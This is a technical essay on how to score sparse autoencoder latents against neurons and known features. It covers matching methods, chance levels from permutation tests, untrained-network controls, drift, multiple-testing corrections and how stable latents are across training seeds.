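In a transformer, one candidate for matching to a known property is a raw coordinate, which is one entry of the vector passed from layer to layer. These coordinates are arbitrary, because one could rotate the space and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the network's output. A neuron after the nonlinearity is less arbitrary, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately and a rotation would change the result. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent is a direction learned during training, and it depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity setting and the random starting point.

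The table shows the responses of three pairs of units to four gratings. The last column gives each unit's OSI, computed after averaging its responses over the two spatial frequencies.

| Unit | Vertical, coarse | Vertical, fine | Horizontal, coarse | Horizontal, fine | OSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
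| C1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pair B is pair A rotated by 45 degrees, with a constant added to keep the responses from going negative. The rotation loses no information, but it turns one perfectly selective unit and one unselective unit into two moderately selective ones. If the neurons in V1 are mixtures like pair B, an SAE that works well should return features like pair A, which would match the neurons poorly.

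### One feature to one neuron

The most literal test correlates the responses of every feature with the responses of every neuron over the same stimuli, then pairs them off:

$$C_{ij} = \text{corr}(f_i, r_j), \qquad \text{score} = \max_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} C_{\pi(j)\,j}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the list of responses of feature $i$, $r_j$ is the list for neuron $j$, and $\pi$ gives each of the $n$ neurons a different feature. Standard algorithms find the best assignment exactly. Allowing neurons to share a feature can raise the average correlation. Suppose feature 1 correlates with two neurons at 0.9 and 0.8, while feature 2 correlates with them at 0.6 and 0.1. Matching each neuron to its most correlated feature gives an average of 0.85, but uses feature 1 for both neurons. The best assignment without sharing gives 0.7.

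Arend, Han and colleagues reported in 2018 that many single units in image networks correspond to single neurons in the brain, and that the correspondence was stronger in networks that recognised objects better. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared SAE latents from six image networks with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. The biological units were therefore voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons. They matched each voxel to its most similar latent, and several voxels could share the same one. The best similarity was 0.76, but the average over voxels was 0.20 to 0.29, depending on the person. Mao and colleagues also left out the step that sets negative latents to zero, so they were comparing the voxels with linear projections of the network's activity, which are not sparse.

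Correlation ignores the baseline and the size of a response, so the barely modulated unit $100 + \cos 2\theta$ correlates perfectly with $1 + \cos 2\theta$. The test also assumes that the neuron is the right unit in the brain. Pair B scores only 0.71 against pair A, although the two pairs carry identical information.

### One feature to a label

Researchers can also treat a feature as a detector and ask how well it picks out stimuli with a given label, such as "vertical":

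$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

$TP$ counts the vertical stimuli that activate the feature, $FP$ the non-vertical stimuli that activate it, and $FN$ the vertical stimuli that don't. These counts depend on the threshold for calling the feature active. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random vertical stimulus activates the feature more strongly than a random non-vertical one does, with ties counting as half.

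Precision also depends on how common the label is. A feature that switches on for 90% of vertical gratings and 5% of all others has a precision of 0.95 if the two groups are the same size, but only 0.34 if one grating in 36 is vertical. Its AUC is 0.93 in both cases. A paper that reports only the AUC could present this feature as an excellent vertical detector even if about two thirds of its activations were to other gratings.

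Labeling a feature from the inputs that activate it most allows a check of its precision but misses failures of recall, where an input fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured recall in a language model. The researchers took passages that activated a feature, had a second model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. Of 1,347 features with a high automated interpretability score, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine activating passages, so bad imitations don't explain the result.

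Average recall fell as the SAEs got wider. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on inputs that a more specific feature already covers. A feature for mathematics might fire on all mathematics except algebra, because the SAE has a separate algebra feature and training for sparsity favours using one latent instead of two. In vision, a general edge detector could fail to fire on furry edges for the same reason.

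A label also divides a continuous variable into bins. A feature with a half-width of 20 degrees will look imprecise if the label "vertical" covers only orientations within 5 degrees of vertical, even if the feature's tuning curve is identical to a real neuron's.

### One distribution to another

A third approach measures a property such as the gOSI in every feature and asks whether the values are distributed as they are among neurons. No feature needs a partner. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is a common measure of the difference:

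$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{model}}(x) - F_{\text{neurons}}(x)\right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the fraction of units with a value of at most $x$.

In *Multi-scale hierarchical neural network models that bridge from single neurons*, Marques, Schrimpf and DiCarlo (2021) built a benchmark for V1 by repeating published experiments on model units. They made 736 candidate models by taking 13 image networks, trying several layers of each as V1, and varying how many degrees of the visual field an image was assumed to cover. They placed the stimuli on each unit's receptive field and rescaled the activations so that typical baseline and peak responses matched macaque firing rates.

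The benchmark covers 22 properties in seven groups: orientation tuning, spatial frequency tuning, receptive field size, suppression by stimuli outside the receptive field, preference for natural textures over noise, selectivity among textures, and response strength. The score for each property is

$$\frac{1 - D_{\text{model, neurons}}}{1 - D_{\text{neurons, neurons}}},$$

with each $D$ scaled by its largest possible value. $D_{\text{neurons, neurons}}$ estimates how far two biological samples would differ by chance, so a score of 1 means the model is as close to the neurons as another experiment would be. Marques and colleagues averaged the scores within each group and then across groups.

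The best network scored 0.81. For every property, at least one network scored above 0.9, but no single layer got them all right, and on some pairs of properties a better score on one tended to go with a worse score on the other. A classical model of V1, made of oriented filters followed by simple-cell and complex-cell nonlinearities, scored 0.90. Its filter parameters came from published V1 measurements, which probably explains part of its lead. A version without those constraints scored 0.70.

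Across 52 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.79 with how closely a network's object recognition errors resembled those of humans. The orientation tuning score was negatively correlated with this resemblance, which is a reason for caution about judging a network, or an SAE, by orientation alone.

Researchers have added features of the primate visual system to a standard ResNet50 network, including finer sampling at the centre of gaze and antagonism between the centre and surround of each receptive field. They reported the top overall V1 score on Brain-Score, a public collection of comparisons between networks and brains. Brain-Score tests a network's own units. The same procedure would work for SAE latents, but similarity to neurons would be a doubtful target, since good latents may well be more selective than neurons.

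A distribution also does not show what the units encode jointly. Pairs A and C have identical OSI distributions, but pair C's responses do not distinguish a coarse grating from a fine one.

### One population to another

Representational similarity analysis compares whole populations without matching any units. For each pair of stimuli $i$ and $j$, it computes the distance between the population's two response vectors, $d(a_i, a_j)$. It does the same for the second population and correlates the two lists:

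$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}\left(\{d(a_i, a_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d(b_i, b_j)\}_{i<j}\right).$$

*IRIS* replaces the second list with the differences in orientation between the gratings, which tests whether similar orientations produce similar activity.

With ordinary straight-line distance, pair B scores 1 against pair A, because a rotation preserves every distance, while pair C scores 0.5. Comparing the distributions of OSI reverses the ranking, with pair C matching pair A exactly and pair B at a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.5. Both rankings are valid because the distribution describes individual units and the distances describe how the population as a whole separates stimuli. But a score that stays the same when a rotation mixes the latents can't show whether an SAE has isolated orientation in single latents.

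The analysis can also exaggerate a weak signal. Suppose one population has the response vector $(10, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$, where orientation accounts for only 1% of the squared length, and another has $(\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$. Under cosine distance, which *IRIS* uses, the distances between orientations are much smaller in the first population but in exactly the same proportions, so both populations get the same score.

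### Why one variable needs many features

In the examples so far, one feature could represent "vertical". Orientation as a whole is a circle, which a network can represent with two numbers, $h(\theta) = (\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$. A standard SAE needs at least three latents to cover that circle, because its coefficients can't be negative and two directions can therefore only reconstruct the part of the plane between them.

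Sparsity pushes the number up further. Suppose the SAE has $m$ evenly spaced directions but can use only one at a time for orientation. It will use the nearest, and the average squared error, as a fraction of the squared length of $h$, will be

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{m}.$$

This is 18% for four latents, 5% for eight and 1.3% for sixteen. Each latent is active over $180/m$ degrees, so going from eight latents to sixteen narrows the range from 22.5 degrees to about 11, even though the network is unchanged. In this simple case, the width of a feature's tuning curve depends on how many of the SAE's latents are available for orientation, and a width typical of V1 could mean only that the dictionary happened to be the right size.

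If the SAE can use two latents at once, three directions are enough to reconstruct the circle without error, but the $\|z\|_1$ penalty is still lower with more directions. For a point midway between two neighbouring directions, the coefficients add up to 2 with three directions and 1.08 with eight.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the same problem in language models. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface along which a concept varies, such as the circle of orientations or the days of the week. They say that an SAE captures a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ if a fixed group $S$ of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions $k$ that the manifold occupies, rebuilds every point on it:

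$$\left\|x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)D_i\right\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{M}, \qquad |S| \le k.$$

(Taken strictly, this excludes a circle centred on zero when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the circle occupies two dimensions but needs three nonnegative latents.) The alternative is tiling, where different latents cover different stretches of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when the tiles are nearly separate and dilution when many redundant latents overlap.

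In tests on artificial data with 48 known shapes, SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. Five kinds of SAE trained on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B needed many more latents to rebuild a manifold than the manifold had dimensions, so they were diluting the manifolds. Individual latents had smooth, overlapping tuning curves much like those of neurons. On the manifold of years, some latents followed the last digit, firing every ten years, while others followed the decade.

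When several latents represent orientation, it seems better to score them as a group, by checking that their preferred angles cover the circle without gaps and that orientation can be decoded from the latents together. A score based on finding a single orientation latent will treat eight well-placed latents as a failure. Counting the orientation-selective latents instead will favor a larger dictionary, even when it has only divided the same circle into narrower pieces. Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary divides what a smaller one represented with a single latent.

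Finding the group without labels is harder. Latents for vertical and horizontal point in opposite directions on the circle above, so clustering by direction would separate them. Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fire together, using a model from the physics of magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\right).$$

Each $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not, $h_i$ accounts for how often it fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$. A strongly negative $J_{ij}$ means that the two tend not to be active together, as would be the case for latents that cover different stretches of one manifold. Strong links of either sign therefore suggest that latents belong to the same group. Grouping by these links separated the features for colours, days and temperature, while grouping by similarity of direction did not, though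 the comparison used only three latents per concept. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping after training as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

The shape of the tiles also depends on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) showed that a standard latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activity space, while a TopK latent is active within a range of directions. Suppose that activity grows in proportion to contrast $c$, and that a standard latent computes $\max(0, c\cos 2\Delta - 0.5)$ at $\Delta$ degrees from its preferred orientation. At $c = 1$ it is active up to 30 degrees away, but at $c = 0.6$ only up to 17. A TopK latent without offsets would keep its range, since scaling all the activity doesn't change which latents are largest. The tuning width of neurons in cats also stays roughly constant as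 contrast changes, so the two designs could get different scores for biological realism from the same network.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The known property can also come from an artificial network. Researchers have catalogued the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, neuron by neuron. The best-studied family is a set of ten neurons in layer 3b, described by Cammarata and colleagues in *Curve Detectors* (2020). Each neuron responds most to curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, whatever the brightness, texture or colour. *Curve Detectors* reports that the ten neurons together span all orientations.

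In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers and used the curve detectors as a test. For layer 3b, Gorton trained the SAE only on neurons from the parallel branch that contains most of the curve detectors, with eight latents per neuron. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of known orientation and radius, as the 2020 study had done, and plotted the responses of neurons and latents side by side.

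Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others peaked in the gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations, where no single neuron responded strongly. Gorton presents these as detectors that the network already had, spread over several neurons so that nobody could find them by examining one neuron at a time.

Recovering the known neurons is a modest result, because their activations were entries in the vectors the SAE trained on, and an SAE that copied its input would have found them too. The latents that fill the gaps between the neurons' preferred angles are more interesting but harder to interpret. A curve at an in-between angle presumably activates the neurons on either side of the gap weakly, and an SAE that tiles the circle would assign a latent to that combination whether or not the network uses it as a separate feature. These latents show that the SAE covers the range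 of angles more evenly than the neurons do. Showing that the network has extra detectors would require evidence that later layers use them.

Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, which earlier researchers had suspected of mixing two features. The SAE split it into two single-curve latents and a third that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. In these, the double-curve latent was weaker and the single-curve latents were stronger, so how the SAE split the neuron depended partly on the penalty. The SAE also split a neuron for furry boundaries into a general boundary latent and a fur-specific one, which may be a useful separation or the kind of splitting that can lower recall.

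Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples, but does not report how many latents matched. An appendix revises one of its assumptions. When Gorton trained an SAE on all the branches of layer 3b together, no latent lay wholly within the branch used before, and many were spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so they were a favourable case for the original method. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied the branches further, and *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) examined symmetry within feature families.

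### Single neurons against other directions

This assumes that directions other than single neurons are worth looking for, in brains as well as in networks. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* with an interpretability index. For any direction in activity space, they took the five images that activated it most and averaged the visual similarity between them, as measured using another network. The measure predicted human judgements of the same kind moderately well for early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71.

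Klindt and colleagues compared the 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50 network with 256 directions, each the centre of a cluster of activity patterns found by K-means. The clusters had a higher interpretability index than both the neurons and a small SAE. The researchers repeated the comparison on two sets of macaque recordings, one from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects, and one from 159 neurons in an area that responds to faces. In both, the images that activated a cluster were easier to predict than those that activated a neuron. In brain scans of one person looking at photographs, the clusters did better than single voxels in every visual area tested, including V1. The clusters were also more consistent than the voxels across people and across sessions.

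This fits the idea that the brain spreads features over many neurons, but K-means has two advantages whether or not that is true. It groups images that produce similar activity, so the top images for a cluster should resemble one another almost by construction. A direction that pools many neurons or voxels will also usually be less noisy than any one of them, which could account for some of the consistency between sessions. Unlike sparse coding, K-means assigns each image to a single cluster, so it can't describe an image as a combination of several features.

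For the face area, Klindt and colleagues had something closer to a reference. An earlier study had found that individual neurons there line up with factors that other unsupervised models had extracted from face images. Such factors might describe how one face differs from another. The K-means directions lined up with them even better than the neurons did. Because the factors came from models, this result is more an agreement between methods than a test against measured biology.

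Klindt and colleagues also ran their ResNet50 analysis on untrained networks with random weights. The clusters were again more interpretable than the single neurons.

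## Chance levels, controls and repeatability

Klindt and colleagues' clusters scored well even in untrained networks, so a high score is weak evidence of a learned feature until we know what score to expect without one. A score's null distribution is the distribution of values it takes when the feature and the property are unrelated. Building one is hard because researchers have to break the relation between the two while leaving everything else unchanged.

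### A permutation test for orientation tuning

*IRIS* uses 720 full-contrast gratings inside a soft-edged window, one for each combination of 36 orientations, four phases and five spatial frequencies. The gratings are coarse, so the test may miss units tuned to finer texture. For a network that cuts its images into 14-pixel patches, the paper's formula gives the finest grating 5.25 cycles per image, or about three patches per cycle.

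For every network, and at each of nine depths, *IRIS* trains a separate SAE with 2,048 latents. The training data are the activations for 256 photographs. With 14-pixel patches this comes to about 66,000 vectors, and training goes through them roughly 31 times. Each unit then goes through a permutation test:

1. Compute the gOSI of the unit's tuning curve at each of the five spatial frequencies and keep the highest.
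2. Shuffle the orientation labels on all five curves, so that each response belongs to a random angle. Compute the five gOSIs again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are $B$ shuffled values.
4. Compute $p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)$, where $k$ is the number of shuffled values at least as high as the real one.
5. Count the unit as orientation-selective if $p$ is below 0.05.

Step 2 keeps the highest of the five values because step 1 does. For an untuned unit, each curve has a 5% chance of exceeding the 5% threshold for a single curve, but the best of five independent curves has a $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, chance. Taking the best of five curves from the shuffled data as well corrects for this.

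In general, more units passed in early layers than in late ones, and how deep they persisted depended on how the network was trained. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, kept the most selective units in its deep layers. AIMv2, which learns to predict its input piece by piece, lost them earliest. The similarity score in *IRIS*, which compares distances between activity patterns with differences in orientation, typically rose and then fell with depth. It stayed high to about 60% of the depth in DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels by matching their own outputs. In AIMv2 it had collapsed by 10% of the depth, and in MAE it was still rising at the last layer. A linear decoder recovered orientation almost perfectly at every depth of every network, so a fall in the similarity score means only that other properties had come to dominate the distances.

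*IRIS* concludes that the training method matters more than data or architecture, but the evidence is thin. The main comparison uses one large network per method, and those networks also differ in their training data. A control varied the data alone, but only among networks that learn to match images with captions. Within most families, small and large networks gave nearly identical similarity curves at the same relative depth. The exception was AIMv2, whose larger versions are wider but no deeper. Their curves were very different, so AIMv2's early collapse may depend on width as well as training.

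The study also found that, in six networks, the similarity score peaked at or near the best depth from which to start fine-tuning. The score ranked first among nine candidate predictors. Even if all nine were useless, one would rank first, so this result needs the same kind of allowance for chance as the choice among five spatial frequencies. *IRIS* acknowledges that none of its statistics here is a formal significance test.

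### What shuffling does to a smooth curve

Permutation tests work well on recordings if the experimenter shuffles single trials among the orientations. The trials are noisy, so the shuffled curves show how much tuning would appear from noise alone, and a preference weaker than that fails the test. A frozen network has no noise, and *IRIS* shuffles the points of a finished curve. Neighbouring points on that curve tend to be similar, because gratings 5 degrees apart look similar. Shuffling makes the curve jagged, so the test compares the gOSI of a smooth curve with that of jagged ones. *IRIS* does not discuss this problem, but its formulas are enough to work out how serious it is.

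The earlier unit $100 + \cos 2\theta$ varies by only 1% but has a gOSI of 0.5 once the baseline is removed. Shuffling its 36 points gives a gOSI of about 0.11 on average, and only 5% of shuffles exceed 0.21. For the best of five independently shuffled curves, that 5% threshold rises to about 0.26. The unit is well above both thresholds. Leaving the baseline in would not change the result for a single curve, because it lowers the real and shuffled values by the same factor.

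More generally, a single curve measured at $N$ angles passes when approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance in the 180-degree wave}}{\text{total variance of the curve}} > \frac{2\ln 20}{N-1}.$$

The 180-degree wave is the part of the curve that rises and falls once over the full range of orientations. For 36 angles, the threshold is 17% of the variance. The inequality depends on the curve's shape, not on how much the response varies. If the 36 responses were independent random numbers, the wave would hold 6% of the variance on average, and 5% of units would pass. A smooth curve, however, consists of a few slow waves. A random mixture of the three slowest, with equal strength on average, passes about 69% of the time, although nothing in its construction favours a single preferred orientation.

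Brookshire made a similar objection to studies of rhythms in behaviour. According to *Attention rhythmically samples multi-feature objects in working memory*, shuffling the time points destroys the similarity between neighbouring points, so more than 5% of the tests give false positives. Brookshire instead compares the data with a model that has the same short-term similarity but no rhythm.

Sliding a tuning curve around the circle keeps it smooth, unlike shuffling, but changes only the preferred angle. The gOSI stays exactly the same, so sliding cannot give a chance level for it. Sliding can test whether a feature's curve lines up with a particular neuron's, although 36 angles allow only 36 positions, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.03. For the gOSI, one could require a minimum modulation relative to the unit's responses to photographs, or add random noise to the images to create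 something like repeated trials. One could also run an untrained network through the same steps.

### Untrained networks and random wiring

*IRIS* includes an untrained control for one network, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which has public training checkpoints. The units are individual neurons after the nonlinearity. After training, early and middle layers had more selective neurons than they had with random weights, while deep layers lost selectivity. The early layers reached their final state soon after training began.

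This control largely fixes the smoothness problem. Neurons with random weights also have smooth curves, and they go through the same baseline subtraction and choice of frequency, so those steps alone are unlikely to explain a difference between the trained and untrained network. However, the control can't identify which neurons are genuinely tuned. If 60% passed after training and 50% before, it wouldn't show which neurons made up the extra 10%. It also doesn't cover the SAE latents, which the comparison of training methods depends on. Covering them would require training new SAEs on the activations of untrained networks.

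Another reason to want an untrained control is that random wiring may be enough to give a simple cell its orientation tuning, without the row of geniculate fields that Hubel and Wiesel proposed. Suppose a cell adds up 400 weakly tuned inputs, each responding as $1 + 0.2\cos 2(\theta - \varphi)$ with a random preferred angle $\varphi$. The total averages 400 and, by chance, typically varies with orientation by about 4 either way, or 1%. If inhibition subtracts 396, the remaining input varies between 0 and 8, and the cell is strongly tuned. Subtracting the minimum in code has the same effect on the numbers, but here the cell's own input really does vary that much.

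Sadeh and Rotter (2015), in *Orientation Selectivity in Inhibition-Dominated Networks of Spiking Neurons*, analysed this effect in simulated networks. Weakly tuned input produced highly selective output without any orientation-specific wiring between the neurons. Such wiring may also be absent in young mice. *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks* notes that experimenters can't detect a significant preference for connections between similarly tuned cells in the visual cortex of mice that have just opened their eyes.

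Pattadkal, Mato and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex*, built a randomly connected model whose selectivity matched experimental observations. The model also predicted that a neuron's preferred orientation should shift with the grating's spatial frequency, and they found evidence of this in mouse V1. This suggests testing learned features at several spatial frequencies. A latent that represents "vertical" should prefer vertical at all of them, while a random mixture probably would not. *IRIS* has the data for this test but analyses only one frequency per unit.

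Similar caution applies to language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A second language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then used it to judge whether words highlighted in other passages activated the latent. In many settings, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so that the input had no consistent structure.

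The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on chess-playing transformers had found a clear advantage for trained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since most words are rare, and that a random network may preserve this sparsity. Consistent with this explanation, latents in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Similarly, a vision network with random weights could pass on the edges in a photograph.

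Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They froze the decoder columns at random values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder columns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on picking out known concepts with single latents, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

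The soft-frozen version is only partly random, because its rule lets each column turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so for any true feature, the closest random column would start at a cosine of about 0.1. Turning 37 degrees toward the feature would raise the cosine to about 0.68, just below the 0.7 at which some researchers count two features as the same.

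An untrained network tests whether a score depends on what the network learned, and a frozen SAE tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. A count of orientation-tuned latents needs both controls because a random direction in a layer full of orientation-tuned units will often be tuned as well.

### Slow drift and false tuning

Neural recordings have a similar smoothness problem. Electrodes move slightly in the brain, animals tire, and a neuron's firing rate drifts over minutes. If the stimulus or the animal's behaviour also changes slowly, it can correlate with the firing rate by chance.

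*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) examined the well-established claim that some neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions, have firing that follows the reward an animal expects from one particular action. Many studies had reported such neurons, usually by relating each neuron's spike counts to the estimated values of two actions and counting the neuron if it was significantly related to exactly one of them.

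One study simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates took a small random step on every trial, and paired them with unrelated simulated learning sessions. The standard method classified 42% of them as action-value neurons. It also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did represent action values, so it could not distinguish the two populations. Without the random steps, the false positive rate was slightly below 10%, as expected from two tests at the 5% level. The significance threshold assumes independent trials, but when firing rates and action values both drift, neighbouring trials carry largely the same information, and the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of trials.

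Counting neurons that relate to exactly one value causes another error, because it treats a non-significant result as proof of no relation. A neuron that tracks the probability of choosing an action depends on both values, but it will be counted if noise hides one of the two correlations. Someone could make the same mistake with SAE latents by calling a latent "orientation only" because a test for spatial frequency was not significant.

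Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found no evidence of action-value neurons when they applied a safer test to recordings in which others had identified them. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* later defended the existence of such neurons. It describes the safer test as comparing each neuron with behaviour from other sessions, which also changes slowly but can't have a real connection to the neuron.

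Drift can also produce orientation tuning if the gratings are shown in order of angle. Suppose a cell's firing rises steadily from 8 to 12 spikes per second while the grating steps through 36 orientations. Its gOSI is 0.07. Subtracting the minimum raises this to 0.33, and would give the same value for any steady rise, however slow. The cell would also pass the shuffling test, because a sine wave with a 180-degree period accounts for about 61% of a straight ramp's variance. Presenting the gratings in random order turns the drift into ordinary noise, but this isn't possible with films, because their frames have to be shown in sequence.

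*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compared several remedies for such correlations on simulated drifting signals, and a pseudosession method performed best. In this method, if the experimenter generated the stimulus sequence at random, the same random process is used to generate thousands of other sequences that the animal might have seen. Researchers correlate the recorded activity with each generated sequence and check where the correlation with the real sequence falls among the results. The neural data are not altered, so they keep their drift. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses this method to test which neurons respond to the side on which a stimulus appears.

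When the experimenter has not randomised the variable, as with an animal's spontaneous behaviour, The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recommends the session permutation test. This test pairs the neural activity of each session with the behaviour of another. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses 1,000 such pairings. The test does not assume that trials or cells are independent, but all sessions must be cut to the same length, and there must be enough of them. Three sessions can be paired in only six ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.17.

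In many experiments the next stimulus depends on what the animal has just done. Harris and Miller (2023) show in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* that researchers can still run an exact test by redrawing the random choices with the probabilities that applied given the animal's earlier actions.

### Thousands of tests at once

If none of the 2,048 latents in an SAE were tuned, about 102 would still pass a valid test at the 5% level by chance. *IRIS* describes no correction for these false positives. If 400 latents passed, including every tuned one, about 87 would be false positives.

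Some layers in *IRIS* had fewer than 20 units that passed, far fewer than chance would give. Most latents in those layers probably stayed at zero for every grating, and a curve of zeros has no gOSI. If so, the share of latents that pass depends partly on how many respond to gratings.

The strictest common correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 2,048 latents this gives 0.000024, and a permutation test needs about 41,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. A more lenient approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those reported. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

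$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,q}{m},$$

and accepts everything up to that point. Here $i$ is the position in the list and $q$ is the tolerated rate. With $q = 0.1$ and 400 latents accepted out of 2,048, the largest accepted p-value can be at most 0.0195.

Neither correction helps when the null distribution is wrong. The cosine curve above scores so far above its shuffled versions that, with enough shuffles, it would pass even Bonferroni's threshold. Spurious correlations caused by drift can also survive correction. In an analysis of tens of thousands of mouse neurons, the activity of about 70% correlated significantly with cryptocurrency prices at the time of the recording, and a large fraction still did after a Bonferroni correction. Harris's methods reduced the false positives to an acceptable level.

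*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations as the originals, both with one another and with the other latents, but no information about the label beyond what the originals already carry. A single classifier then learns to predict the label from originals and copies together. Each latent $j$ gets the score

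$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy. An irrelevant latent is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number of latents with $W_j \le -t$ estimates how many of those with $W_j \ge t$ are false. The procedure selects latents above the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

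The study applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With $q = 0.1$ it selected 129 latents, which implies that at most 11 fell below the corresponding negative threshold.

The study describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A latent for dates could be real and carry no information about whether a reviewer liked a film. The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it requires that swapping a latent with its copy leave the joint distribution unchanged. SAE latents are never negative and usually zero, while the copies are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, which produces negative values and almost never exact zeros.

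Knockoffs could find the latents that carry information about a neuron beyond what the other latents carry, using the neuron's spike count in place of the film rating. The samples would have to be independent, so drift would have to be accounted for first.

### Repeating the training

A latent that passes every test in one SAE may be missing from another. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed, which sets the random starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if its decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder column in that SAE. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many latents recurred in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

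Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. Their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents depended on the design:

| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with $\lVert z\rVert_1$ penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
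| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The standard SAE was by far the most repeatable but explained the least variance. *IRIS* uses this type, which is encouraging, but its SAEs train on only about two million vectors, counting repeats, compared with a billion for the GPT-2 SAEs in the table. In the TopK design, the share of unstable features fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% after ten billion vectors.

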